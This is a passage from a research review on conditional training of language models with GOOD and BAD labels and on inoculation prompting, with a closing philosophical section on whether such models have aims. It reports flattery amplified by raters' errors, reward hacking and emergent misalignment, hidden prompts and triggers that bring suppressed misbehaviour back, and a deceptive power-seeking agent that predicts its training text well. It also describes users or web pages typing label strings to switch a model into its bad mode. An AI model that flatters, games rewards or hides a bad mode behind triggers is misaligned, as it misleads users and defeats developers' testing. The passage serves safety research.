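
For a single decision, Russo's formula gives the effect of any other rule:

gain = gain from proportional labels × (V′ / V) × ρ

V measures how much the chance of GOOD varies between actions under proportional labels (its standard deviation divided by its mean), V′ is the same quantity under the other rule, and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of chances. Requiring a payment of at least 5 separates the machines more sharply than proportional labels do, and both rules rank the machines in the same order, so the gain rises from 1.33 to 1.64. Requiring a payment of 10 separates them even more sharply but reverses their order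 (ρ = −1), which results in a loss of 2. Russo found the same pattern in a simulation with 100 actions. Raising the threshold helped up to a point, after which it favored volatile actions with poor averages.

### The scorer's errors become part of the label

In text, "good" means whatever the scorer marked good. Suppose users ask for opinions on business plans with an obvious flaw. In the training data, 30% of the replies flatter the user and 70% point out the flaw. Raters approve 80% of the flattering replies and 40% of the others, so flattery makes up 0.24 of the 0.52 approved replies, or 46%. A model that learns the label perfectly will flatter at that rate when prompted with the GOOD label, up from 30% in the training data.

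Russo's formula applies here too, with the raters' approval as the rule and the usefulness of the reply as the real goal. Approval clearly separates the two kinds of reply but correlates negatively with usefulness, so conditioning on GOOD makes the advice worse, as filtering would. Chen and colleagues warn that people with bad intentions could also design rewards that lead a return-conditioned model to behave in unintended ways.

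One round of labelling limits the damage because it only reweights existing text. Chen and colleagues conjecture that this is why the decision transformer needs none of the safeguards that other offline methods use. Those methods train a network to estimate the value of actions and then search for high estimates, which tends to turn up actions whose estimates are wrong. A label-conditioned model learns the errors in its data but does not search for new ones.

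### Sampling again under the top label

Quark samples repeatedly under the top label, so its new samples can include replies better than any in the first batch. Under the bound derived earlier, if the best fifth of each round's new samples gets the top label, one round can make a reply at most 5 times as likely, but ten rounds can make it up to 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, times as likely. An excellent reply that the original model would write once in a million tries could become common.

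The same multiplication applies to the scorer's mistakes. If each round trains only on newly approved replies, the odds of flattery in the business-plan example double every time:

| Round | Flattering replies | Approved by raters |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | 52% |
| 1 | 46% | 58% |
| 2 | 63% | 65% |
| 3 | 77% | 71% |
| 5 | 93% | 77% |

After n rounds, the probability of a reply is proportional to p(x) · p(good | x)ⁿ. Guidance of strength n has the same target distribution, as does reinforcement learning with a penalty weight of 1/n. Quark's distribution changes more slowly because it keeps samples from earlier rounds in the pool and penalises divergence from the original model.

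Russo shows that if a program draws new samples after every small update and trains only on the successful ones, each update points in the same direction as one from REINFORCE, a classic reinforcement learning algorithm. With more updates per batch, training instead moves towards a fixed target, the original model conditioned on success. He also notes that nothing forces the program to explore, so training can stall if the model's outputs become too similar.

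A scorer's mistake is harder to notice than luck. A model that imitates winning plays on machine A cannot reproduce the luck, so its average payment falls and the developer sees the problem. But if a scorer gives high marks to a flattering phrase, the model can repeat the phrase and get high marks every time, so its score rises while its replies get worse.

Only a judge who does not share the scorer's errors can detect that a model has learned them. The model trained with Quark may have partly learned the toxicity classifier's errors, which would explain why human raters found a smaller difference between the models than the classifier measured. Alternatively, the raters may have seen too little toxic text to tell the models apart.

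## How does the model behave without the label, or under the bad one?

Most reported results on conditional training are for text written under the best label. When a model runs under a worse label or with none, its behaviour depends largely on how strict the developers' threshold was and which text they left unlabelled.

### Three modes of one model

The good mode has the most evidence behind it, including the drop in toxicity that Korbak and colleagues measured in their 2023 paper.

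There is little evidence on how models behave under the bad label. In an online discussion of "Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences", Korbak reported that the models tended to write toxic text after BAD, but he gave no figures. He also noted that the threshold for GOOD was strict, so BAD also covered a lot of harmless text.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose 2% of the sentences on a forum are insults, and the scorer catches them all. A strict developer labels only the most courteous 5% of sentences GOOD. A lenient one labels only the worst 5% BAD. If both leave a few random sentences unlabelled, a model that learns the labels perfectly writes insults at these rates:

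| Threshold | After GOOD | No label | After BAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (5% GOOD) | 0% | 2% | 2.1% |
| Lenient (95% GOOD) | 0% | 2% | 40% |

Under the strict threshold, BAD means little more than "not exceptionally polite". Averaged over the corpus, it raises the probability of any sentence by a factor of at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If Korbak and colleagues' toxicity model learned its labels well, its text after BAD should be only slightly more toxic than a plain model's, and the toxic samples may only reflect what the web contains. A lenient threshold labels more text GOOD, so GOOD is less selective and BAD covers a much more toxic set of sentences.

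Korbak also said that his team had not systematically compared the model's capabilities in the two modes. That comparison would test whether what a model learns from BAD passages is also available under GOOD, as the case for labelling over filtering assumes. If some knowledge is available only under BAD, labelling loses part of its advantage, and tests run under GOOD understate what the model can do. Labels can change measured ability, as Gao and colleagues found when they used website names as labels on common-sense questions.

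The default mode depends on the unlabelled text in the training data:

- If every passage had a label, the model has never seen text without one. Gao and colleagues' model did worse than an ordinary model in this situation.
- If the developers left labels off a random few passages, as Korbak and colleagues did for about 1% of sentences, those passages are a fair sample of the corpus. The default mode should then resemble a plain model, insults included.
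- If the developers labelled only the harmful text, as in *Safety Pretraining*, the unlabelled text is the clean text, and the default mode should resemble a filtered model.

So training with a GOOD label does not make a model well behaved in general. If a software error drops the label from a request, a model of the second kind writes like the web again. If it can write labels itself, it may also start its output with a label, which would be BAD about 95% of the time at Korbak and colleagues' toxicity threshold.

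### Who can set the label

On a hosted service, the developer's program can put GOOD in front of every request without users seeing it. If the labels are special tokens, the program can also treat anything a user types as ordinary text, so that it never becomes a label. Labels made of ordinary words lack this protection. Anyone who knows SteerLM's format can type "quality:0,toxicity:9", and a web page that an AI agent reads can contain the same words, although a label in an unusual position may have less effect.

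Once a developer publishes the model's weights, every user becomes a label setter and can replace GOOD with BAD or leave it out.

If the model can generate label tokens, it can also set its own label, and a single BAD in the middle of a reply could change everything after it. Developers can prevent this by setting the probability of those tokens to zero during generation, as Korbak and colleagues did in two of their three tasks.

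### Deleting the bad label before release

A reader in the discussion with Korbak proposed deleting the BAD token just before public release. This would erase the token's embedding, the list of numbers the model stores for it, so anyone who wanted the bad mode would have to rediscover it. In reply, someone suggested also blocking the corresponding direction in the model's internal activity, so that other inputs could not produce the same signal.

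Deleting the BAD token would stop users from typing it and the model from writing it. But the other parameters would still hold what the model learned from the BAD passages, and someone with the weights could recover the behaviour by further training. Ordinary text in the prompt might be enough to bring it out, since a paragraph of insults is strong evidence that more will follow. With a strict threshold, deletion would achieve little, because the model behaves almost the same without a label as it does under BAD.

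*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, including Korbak, 2026) comes close to testing the idea. The researchers invented a token that developers could block. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model, which had finished pretraining, on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents about AI systems. In these documents, the token names a special mode in which the AI systems give dangerous advice, deceive people or help malicious users, and they behave normally outside it.

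The researchers then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice. They put the token in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. Fine-tuning on bad advice like this often makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment.

Without the token, the model gave risky advice at a rate of 0.21, against 0.49 for a comparison model without the special documents. On six tests of other misbehaviour, the rates were 0.17 and 0.41. The researchers then told the model that it was in "quarantine", "sandbox" or "simulation" mode. These prompts resembled the ones from fine-tuning but contained only ordinary words.

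| Mode named in the prompt | Risky advice | Other misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Sandbox | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Simulation | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Quarantine | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The word "quarantine" brought risky advice back to about the level of the comparison model. Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, all four prompts gave rates of 0.00 or 0.02, so the prompts alone did not cause the behaviour. Deleting the special token would not have stopped the word from having this effect.

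### Asking for bad behaviour during training

O'Brien and colleagues built on a simpler method called inoculation prompting. The developer takes training examples that show a bad behaviour, adds an instruction asking for that behaviour, and leaves the instruction out after training. The instruction works like a BAD label, and the aim is for the model to behave well without it. Unlike conditional training, the method needs only a description of the unwanted behaviour, not a grade for each example.

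Two groups independently developed inoculation prompting and published it in October 2025. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics questions with answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated questions in the same way. When every training example carried the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English without that prompt, still often in capitals. When the training prompt was about capital letters instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never in capitals.

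The result was similar when half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. A model trained without any prompt later used Spanish about 60% of the time, while one trained with the Spanish prompt on only the Spanish half reliably used French.

They also produced emergent misalignment with three narrow datasets: code with hidden security flaws, answers that cheat on a task's reward, and odd tastes in art and music, such as a liking for "Out-of-tune recorder solos". Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced hostile and harmful answers to general questions in all three cases, though a very small number remained.

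Without the prompt, the models avoided only the kind of misbehaviour that the prompt had described. Models trained on flawed code under the "evil" prompt still wrote flawed code after the prompt was removed. Tan and colleagues suggest that this happened because their prompt targeted the broad misbehaviour and not the narrow habit. Keeping the narrow habit is useful when it is a wanted skill, but writing flawed code is not.

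The other group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, adopted the name at Tan's suggestion. They tested whether a model can learn a skill from examples that also teach a bad habit, in four settings:

| Skill | Bad habit in the examples | Instruction during training | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | Returning the answer to the one visible test | Pass only that test | Qwen 2 7B |
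| Scoring restaurant reviews | Rating a review higher if it mentions ambiance | Rate those reviews higher | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Always telling users that they are right | Treat the user's answer as correct | Gemma 2B Instruct |
| Replying on a debate forum | Insulting people | Write a mean reply | Qwen 2 7B |

In the Python task, a solution counted as correct only if it also passed two hidden tests. Models trained with two of the four inoculation prompts solved more problems than the untrained model, although every example they had trained on was a cheat. In the review task, the best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading examples. In the forum task, training with four of the five prompts led to fewer insults than ordinary training followed by a safety instruction at test time.

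Small changes in a prompt's wording could make a large difference. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery in the mathematics task, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it far less effective. Preliminary runs on the Python and forum tasks suggest that the prompts' protection may weaken with longer training. On data without the bad habit, the prompts did not significantly reduce task performance, but the forum model became worse at following instructions.

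### Why would asking for it help?

Both groups propose that the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. The arithmetic of next-token training supports this, because each update pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose an English-speaking model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01, and an instruction to speak Spanish raises it to 0.95. Then 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.05, so the push is about 20 times smaller. If the training text is also in capital letters, the instruction doesn't make them less surprising, so the model still learns to use them.

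If this explanation is right, relevant instructions should work better than irrelevant ones, and two studies found that they do. Tan and colleagues tested a placebo that closely resembled a working prompt about code but left out the statement that the code contains errors, and it did not prevent emergent misalignment. In Wichers and colleagues' experiments, unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid the programming language C#, also did much worse than relevant ones.

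The explanation also predicts that instructions producing more of the bad behaviour before training should protect better against it during training. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in four comparisons. The fifth, the Python task with Qwen 2, counts against the explanation because none of the inoculation prompts made the model cheat before training, yet they still reduced cheating afterwards. The prompts may have worked because this model had no instruction training at the start and learned to follow instructions during fine-tuning.

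Tan and colleagues also taught a 7-billion-parameter model meanings for two otherwise meaningless prompts. It learned that it speaks Spanish when told "You are Bob" and writes in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish under one of the two names. Training under Bob suppressed Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did. Training under Alice suppressed capitals, but much less strongly, so the result only partly supports the explanation.

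A competing account, called conditionalization, is that the model learns to behave badly when a particular instruction is in the prompt, as it would with a BAD label. This fits a surprising result in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. Some of their models were trained on documents in which the special token only made AI systems talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or changed nothing. After fine-tuning on risky advice with the token present, these models behaved better without the token than the comparison model did. Their improvement was about two thirds of what documents about unsafe AI had produced on unrelated tests, and about 30% on risky advice. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead, the same harmless documents did not protect the model.

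If the model simply learned less from training, restoring the instruction should produce no more bad behaviour than it did before training, whereas it should produce more if the model learned a rule linking that behaviour to the instruction. Wichers and colleagues tested six models, and two of them followed requests for bad behaviour more readily after training with the instruction than after training without it. Some others showed no difference, and the forum model became less insulting when asked to be insulting.

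### Use in reinforcement learning

Both papers used supervised fine-tuning on existing examples. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model trained with reinforcement learning on the company's production coding tasks had learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. The model had also become misaligned more widely. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that telling the model during training that such cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%. Anthropic also said it had begun using the method to train Claude.

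MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute the effect to what the model learned in pretraining. In ordinary text, people who cheat tend to be dishonest in other ways, so a model that learns to cheat may pick up the rest of that character. If cheating is allowed, it is no longer a sign of bad character.

The model wrote its answers under the same instruction that it later trained on. In another version, the researchers instead added the permission to old records and fine-tuned the model on them, which did not prevent the wider misalignment.

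*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists a drawback specific to reinforcement learning. An instruction that permits cheating can lead the model to try more cheating, and training then strengthens the cheating that scores well.

Recontextualization, which Azarbal and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this by using one instruction to generate responses and another to train on them. Suppose a model writes code under the instruction "Do not special-case the tests". The training program then replaces the instruction with "Special-casing the tests is fine" and trains the model on the same code. Since most of the code is honest, the model learns to write honest code even when it is allowed to cheat. If some of the code does cheat, the permission helps explain it, as in inoculation prompting.

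In terms of conditional training, recontextualization deliberately gives a reply a worse label than the one used to generate it. Tan and colleagues cite Azarbal and colleagues' work as evidence that this can reduce the exploitation of flawed rewards. Quark, by contrast, labels each sample as accurately as it can, because its training relies on the labels to separate good writing from bad.

O'Brien and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on a task that rewarded only dangerous advice. Without protection, nearly all the model's answers became harmful, including those on other subjects. With their most varied set of documents, harmful behaviour stayed close to zero in every run when the token was absent. With ordinary inoculation prompting, the bad behaviour spread in at least one run. Inoculation prompting did better than the special token in a second task that also rewarded following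 formatting instructions. The models trained with the token behaved worse when a question included formatting instructions like those in training, so the formatting had become a partial label for bad behaviour.

### Bad behaviour that survives behind the prompt

A model that behaves well by default can still misbehave under prompts nobody thought to test. Tan and colleagues noticed that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring back emergent misalignment in a model trained on flawed code under the "evil" prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found the same effect with prompts that had no obvious link to code or evil. Their fine-tuned GPT-4.1 also gave hostile answers when told to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI" or "a direct, honest assistant". These prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

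The researchers got a stronger result with 90 questions whose answers matched facts from Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with about 3,000 harmless examples. All the questions asked for the same unusual answer format. When tested in this format, models trained on the data without an inoculation prompt gave Hitler as their name 31% of the time. They then trained ten models under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without this instruction, four of the ten never gave that name and three did so at most 1% of the time, but in one model the behaviour was not suppressed at all.

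With the instruction back in the prompt, the nine successful models gave the name almost every time, well above the original 31%, as conditionalization predicts. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also raised the rate. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but raised the rate to 90% in others that differed only in the random seed. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, since the behaviour returned only under prompts very close to the one used in training.

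Dubiński and colleagues also cite a small experiment by Bejjani in which the prompts that best kept unwanted behavior out of the model's default mode also triggered that behavior most strongly when they were added back to the input. A label that separates two kinds of text well would have both effects.

Developers can create such triggers without adding any instruction. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when asked what to do when bored on a fishing trip. In another test, they mixed flawed code with harmless chat. Even when 90% of the data was flawed code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. With only 20% flawed code, but a system prompt asking for answers in the form of a Python string,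 the rate was 22.3%. Fish and Python formatting acted as BAD labels that nobody had chosen, and deleting a token would not remove them.

Further training on good examples can also hide the problem. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful chat, a model previously trained on flawed code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the Python prompt, it still gave them 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without it. Developers who test only with ordinary questions would miss this, and they cannot easily guess which prompts would reveal it without knowing which bad examples were in the data.

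How closely a prompt's wording matches the training prompt only roughly predicts whether it will bring the behaviour back. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on five kinds of harmful advice under the "evil" prompt. Their 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the "evil" prompt restored. The researchers then tried many other prompts and compared the model's internal activity just before each answer with its average activity on the training examples.

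The behaviour returned more often when the model's internal states matched more closely. The rank correlation was 0.89 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.77 for larger ones, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for similarity in the meaning of the prompts. In a second experiment, where the suppressed habit was writing in capital letters, internal similarity gave correlations of about 0.9, while similarity of meaning gave slightly negative ones. These correlations come from one family of models and do not show that the internal state causes the behaviour. If it does, blocking one token or phrase will not be enough, because many other prompts can put the model in a similar state.

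### Making the hidden mode smaller

The "less pressure" account suggests training on text that the model is already likely to produce under the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write false answers to trivia questions under an instruction to do so, then trained it on those answers under the same instruction. With the instruction restored, it gave misaligned answers to general questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for a model trained on another model's false answers. Prompts that resembled the instruction no longer had any effect. The approach also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Across several versions of the training data, training on less likely text led to more bad behaviour when the prompt was present.

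Including written reasoning in the examples also helped. In a first experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers under the original instruction 18.4% of the time after training on false answers from another model. With answers from a model that reasoned before replying, the rate was 6.3% when the reasoning was removed and 3.1% when it was included. The reasoning often gives an innocent explanation for a false answer, such as that the user asked for one.

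These results suggest that the two accounts are compatible. If an instruction fully explained the bad examples, the model would have almost nothing left to learn from them. Real instructions explain only part of them, and the model appears to learn the rest as a habit tied to the instruction and similar prompts.

Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They first train this adapter to produce the bad behaviour, then keep it attached and fixed while a second adapter learns from the mixed data. At the end they remove the first adapter. With the first adapter attached, the loss was lower at the start of the second stage, as the "less pressure" account predicts.

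This also works for behaviour that no instruction can bring out. In one test, the training answers were in French, written in a cipher that the model could not produce on request. The model learned some French without reliably learning the cipher, although it had seen no unenciphered French in this training. Inoculation prompting failed on the same data. Across the tests, the basic adapter left fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting, but it also retained less of the wanted behaviour. The size of its advantage is unclear because the uncertainty ranges over the nine experiments are wide.

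*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports experiments that gave the inoculation prompt only to training examples with the bad behaviour. The other 5% of examples got an ordinary "helpful assistant" prompt. This reduced average leakage across six set-ups and preserved more of the wanted behaviour. Using a variety of ordinary prompts reduced leakage further. In a set-up about poetic style, however, the single ordinary prompt increased leakage. This method is close to conditional training, because the developer must know which examples are clean and the model sees good and bad text under different labels.

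Another method trains the model to ignore the trigger. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) takes a model already trained with inoculation prompting, records its answers without the inoculation prompt, and then trains it to give the same answers with the prompt. The equivalent for a model with GOOD and BAD labels would be to train it to write after BAD as it does after GOOD, which would remove the difference that conditional training was meant to create.

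## Does a label-conditioned model have aims, or does it transmit someone else's?

Whoever picks the label doesn't decide what GOOD means, so the model may not simply transmit that person's aim. The transmitter view is attractive because the same network can write a courteous reply after GOOD and an insult after BAD, so whoever picks the label seems to supply the aim.

### Three people behind one label

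Suppose a patient asks a hospital's chatbot, "I take warfarin. Can I have ibuprofen for my back?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. A good reply warns the patient and suggests asking a pharmacist about other painkillers. Suppose also that in the chatbot's training data, 40% of the replies to such questions warn about bleeding, 40% only tell the patient to ask a pharmacist, and 20% say ibuprofen is fine.

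The scorer's author decides which replies count as better. The trainer sets the score a reply needs to be labeled GOOD. The label setter, here the hospital, puts GOOD in front of the patient's question.

Say a team of clinicians writes one scorer, which gives warnings 0.9, referrals 0.6 and approvals 0.1. Another scorer predicts how satisfied patients will be, and gives approvals 0.9, warnings 0.6 and referrals 0.3. A model that learns its labels perfectly then replies as follows:

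| Scorer | Threshold | Warns | Only refers | Approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | – | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Clinicians | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Clinicians | 0.8 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Patients | 0.5 | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Patients | 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A stricter threshold gives better advice with the clinicians' scorer, but with the patients' scorer, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 turns a model that usually warns against a dangerous combination into one that always approves it. The hospital puts the same GOOD label in front of the question in all four labelled cases.

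The outcome in the last row can occur even if nobody wants it. The patients liked reassurance, the trainer wanted only the best-rated text, and the hospital wanted safe advice. So a model with no aims of its own may not carry out anyone else's either, because the standard it transmits can differ from the aims of everyone who helped to set it.

In real projects, more people share the responsibility. The toxicity scorer that Korbak and colleagues used came from another team, which had trained it on a public dataset of online comments. The researchers behind that dataset defined toxicity as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that might drive people out of a discussion. Korbak and colleagues then tried several settings, including the threshold, and kept those with the best results on toxicity and closeness to GPT-3.

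### The model as a transmitter

When Korbak and his co-authors presented their 2023 results to AI safety researchers, they suggested that conditional training could avoid some of the risks of training agents with reinforcement learning. An agent trained for reward may pursue something its developers did not intend. Conditional training instead produces a predictive model, or simulator, which on this view has no goals. Their experiments did not test this hypothesis.

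The word "simulator" comes from *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. The essay distinguishes the network from the characters that appear in its text, much as the laws of physics differ from the people who obey them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* takes from janus the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model trained only to predict can simulate agents with any goals. The hospital's model writes as a careful pharmacist who worries about the patient's bleeding after GOOD, and as someone who doesn't care after BAD. The worry belongs to the pharmacist in the text, and the network produces both characters in the same way.

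Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, recommend describing chatbots as actors playing a part. In one of their examples, a chatbot is asked to think of an object for a game of twenty questions. A human player would pick an object and stick to it, but the chatbot doesn't commit to one, so if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier replies. Regenerating the pharmacist's reply might similarly turn a tender warning into a brisk one. Since the two replies were nearly equally likely, neither is strong evidence of an attitude towards the patient.

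*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) works out a version of the transmitter view in more detail. This version, called bibliotechnism, builds on the ideas of the psychologist Alison Gopnik. It holds that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses, and that they have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

Defenders of bibliotechnism have to explain how a machine without intentions can write a new, meaningful sentence. A photocopied leaflet about warfarin gets its meaning from the original, but a chatbot may write a warning that nobody has written before. In response, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that swaps the names in human sentences. If it turns a sentence about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564", the result is false but meaningful, because its words and structure both come from human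 writing. Their rough test for this kind of inheritance is to ask what a model would write if its training data were different; for example, a model trained on gibberish would write gibberish.

The same test works for labels. A model trained on the clinicians' grades produces warnings, and one trained on the patients' grades produces approvals. The text gets its standard from the scorer, just as it gets its meaning from the training data, and at this point we don't need to attribute any wishes to the model.

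Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that these outputs have even inherited meaning. They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. On their view, the chatbot's reply would not literally warn anybody. This seems too strong here because, unlike marks the wind leaves in sand, the reply depends on what clinicians intended.

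### Can the probabilities be read as forecasts?

Another argument for the transmitter view is that the model's probabilities are estimates of facts about the world. If the hospital's model gives warnings a probability of 0.5 after GOOD, it is estimating that half of the approved replies to such questions are warnings. Anyone can check this estimate against labelled replies left out of training. If the true share is 0.5 and the model puts it at 0.6, its average loss on that choice is about 0.02 nats higher than it could be.

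If the network had a goal of its own, such as selling more ibuprofen, then to serve it the network would have to give approvals a higher probability than their share in the training data, and training would push that probability back down. On this argument, a label-conditioned model may describe people with bad aims, but training works against any bias the network itself adds.

After RLHF, it is less clear what the model's probabilities mean. If the hospital trains its model until 98% of the replies are warnings, there may be no collection of texts in which 98% of the replies warn. Some safety researchers therefore read such a number as a measure of how well the reply suits the reward, not as a prediction. Others point out that we know the training objective in both cases, prediction in one and reward in the other, but can't tell from either objective what the trained network itself is pursuing.

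Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same optimum as conditioning, so the 98% can also be read as a forecast of replies that passed a much more demanding scorer. That scorer would have to approve warnings about 74 times as often as the other two kinds of reply. RLHF rarely reaches its optimum, so this reading is approximate at best. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that many fine-tuned models may be predictive but treats this as uncertain for RLHF.

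The forecast argument has gaps even for labelled models. Training corrects a bias only in situations that the data contain, and the correction is weak where those situations are rare. *Conditioning Predictive Models* lists several kinds of network that could forecast well, including a loose collection of heuristics, a predictive model of the world, and a deceptive agent seeking power. A deceptive agent could predict its training text accurately for as long as that served its purpose. The paper argues that prediction is easier to instil than most goals because it is simple. This is a reason for hope, but it is not empirical evidence.

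Some uses of labels also can't be interpreted as forecasting at all. When guidance strength is above 1, the sampling probabilities no longer match frequencies in the labelled text, and in Quark the standard for the top label changes from round to round. The argument therefore fits conditional pretraining with ordinary sampling best, and gets weaker the harder a developer pushes for high scores.

### Reading desires off behaviour

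Frankish (2024) notes in *What are large language models doing* that people converse for reasons. A person who answers a question wants something, such as to help, and believes that the answer will achieve it. Whether a chatbot replies for such reasons depends on what it takes to have a desire, which is very little according to some well-known accounts.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The definition is dispositional, meaning it concerns what someone would do in various circumstances. It doesn't mention feelings or where the desire came from.

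A label-conditioned model can meet a modest version of this condition. Suppose sampling happens to produce an unlucky opening, "Ibuprofen is usually fine". In the training data, 90% of the replies with that opening end there, and the clinicians' scorer approves 5% of them. The other 10% go on to add "but not with warfarin", and the scorer approves 80% of those. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on GOOD raises the probability of the correction from 10% to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%.

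When a reply starts to go wrong, the label makes the model more likely to steer back towards approval. Observers often take such behaviour as a sign of a goal. The steering depends on the label covering the whole reply, because a label for each sentence would not indicate whether the whole reply succeeds. It also stops when the reply ends. If the patient takes the ibuprofen anyway, this chatbot does nothing further, whereas a pharmacist who wanted to prevent the bleeding might telephone. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for desires more striking in AI agents that write code, run tests and change their plans when something fails, since these systems keep working towards a result over many steps.

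Interpretationism, a related view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald use three criteria for a good explanation. It should predict accurately, cover many different situations, and make its predictions easy to derive. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground fails, since no independent evidence shows when the apple wants this. Saying that someone buys coffee because they want coffee does well, and it also predicts that they probably won't want another after the fourth cup.

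There are at least three ways to explain the hospital chatbot's warning:

- The network's parameters and the patient's question together make these words probable.
- The model writes what the clinicians would approve.
- The model wants the patient not to bleed.

The explanation by parameters is accurate, but nobody could use it to predict a reply. The other two are easy to use and usually predict the same reply. Their predictions differ only where the clinicians' grades don't reflect the patient's welfare. For example, if the clinicians happened to favour long replies, a model that wrote what they approve would pad its warnings.

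Explaining the model's outputs by what the clinicians would approve attributes wishes only to the clinicians, so it fits the view that the model transmits someone else's aims. This kind of explanation is clearly enough for the model trained on Python's layout rules, where saying that the model wants tidy code adds nothing. With a complex standard such as good medical advice, it is harder to work out what the clinicians would approve without first asking what someone who cared about the patient would say. The interpretationist case for attributing desires to the model therefore gets stronger as the scorer's standard gets richer. But it supports attributing a desire that conflicts with the standard only if the model's behaviour also conflicts with it.

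### Objections to the desire view

Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open, and several of their reasons apply especially to labels. They note that an AI agent's goals come from the user's instructions, so any desires we attribute to it derive from those instructions. People also take goals from their employers, and a pharmacist who warns patients because she was trained to may still want to warn them. But she would not start recommending dangerous drug combinations because a manager changed one word at the top of a form, whereas a label-conditioned model might if its label changed. How far the model would go depends on the threshold.

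Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that chatbots have desires. Shanahan and others have pointed out that small changes in a prompt can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the outputs as means to a single goal. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation may involve a different agent with its own beliefs and desires, or that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may underlie the varied outputs.

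If the network has separate agents, one writes under GOOD and another under BAD. This is very close to the simulator view, and the two differ only over whether the characters' desires are real. If the network instead has a stable goal, it must pursue that goal under both labels, which rules out the patient's health and the clinicians' approval. The obvious candidate is a desire to write whatever the label calls for. A model with that desire would behave exactly as the transmitter view predicts, so the difference between the two descriptions would be philosophical and would not affect any reply.

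A philosopher can also reject the accounts of desire themselves. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that interpretationism attributes mental states to artificial systems that don't have them. Other theories tie desire to the capacity for pleasure and displeasure, and conditional training gives no reason to think that a model enjoys text labeled GOOD. Lederman and Mahowald accept that interpretationist desires require neither consciousness nor great intelligence. On many philosophical views, spiders and fish have them too.

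Lederman and Mahowald also raise a difficulty for the opposite side, which they call the novel reference problem. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", whose life matched that of the French revolutionary Robespierre. The new name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training data, where nobody called him by that name. On the standard theory, a new name gets its reference from somebody's intention to use it for a particular person, so the problem would disappear if the model had intentions.

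They consider several ways human intentions could fill the gap and reject each one. Feedback from human raters can't be essential, because models without it would probably do the task about as well. The user's intention can't be essential either, since the name would still seem to refer if a random process had produced the prompt. Readers' intentions are the most promising candidate, but a theory based on them would also give meaning to a frog's croak that happened to sound like "rain" on nights before wet weather.

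The random-prompt argument also works against a transmitter view of labelled models that attributes the missing intention to whoever wrote the scorer or set the label. If a software fault put GOOD in front of the question by chance, a name the chatbot invented for the patient's new tablet schedule would still refer to that schedule.

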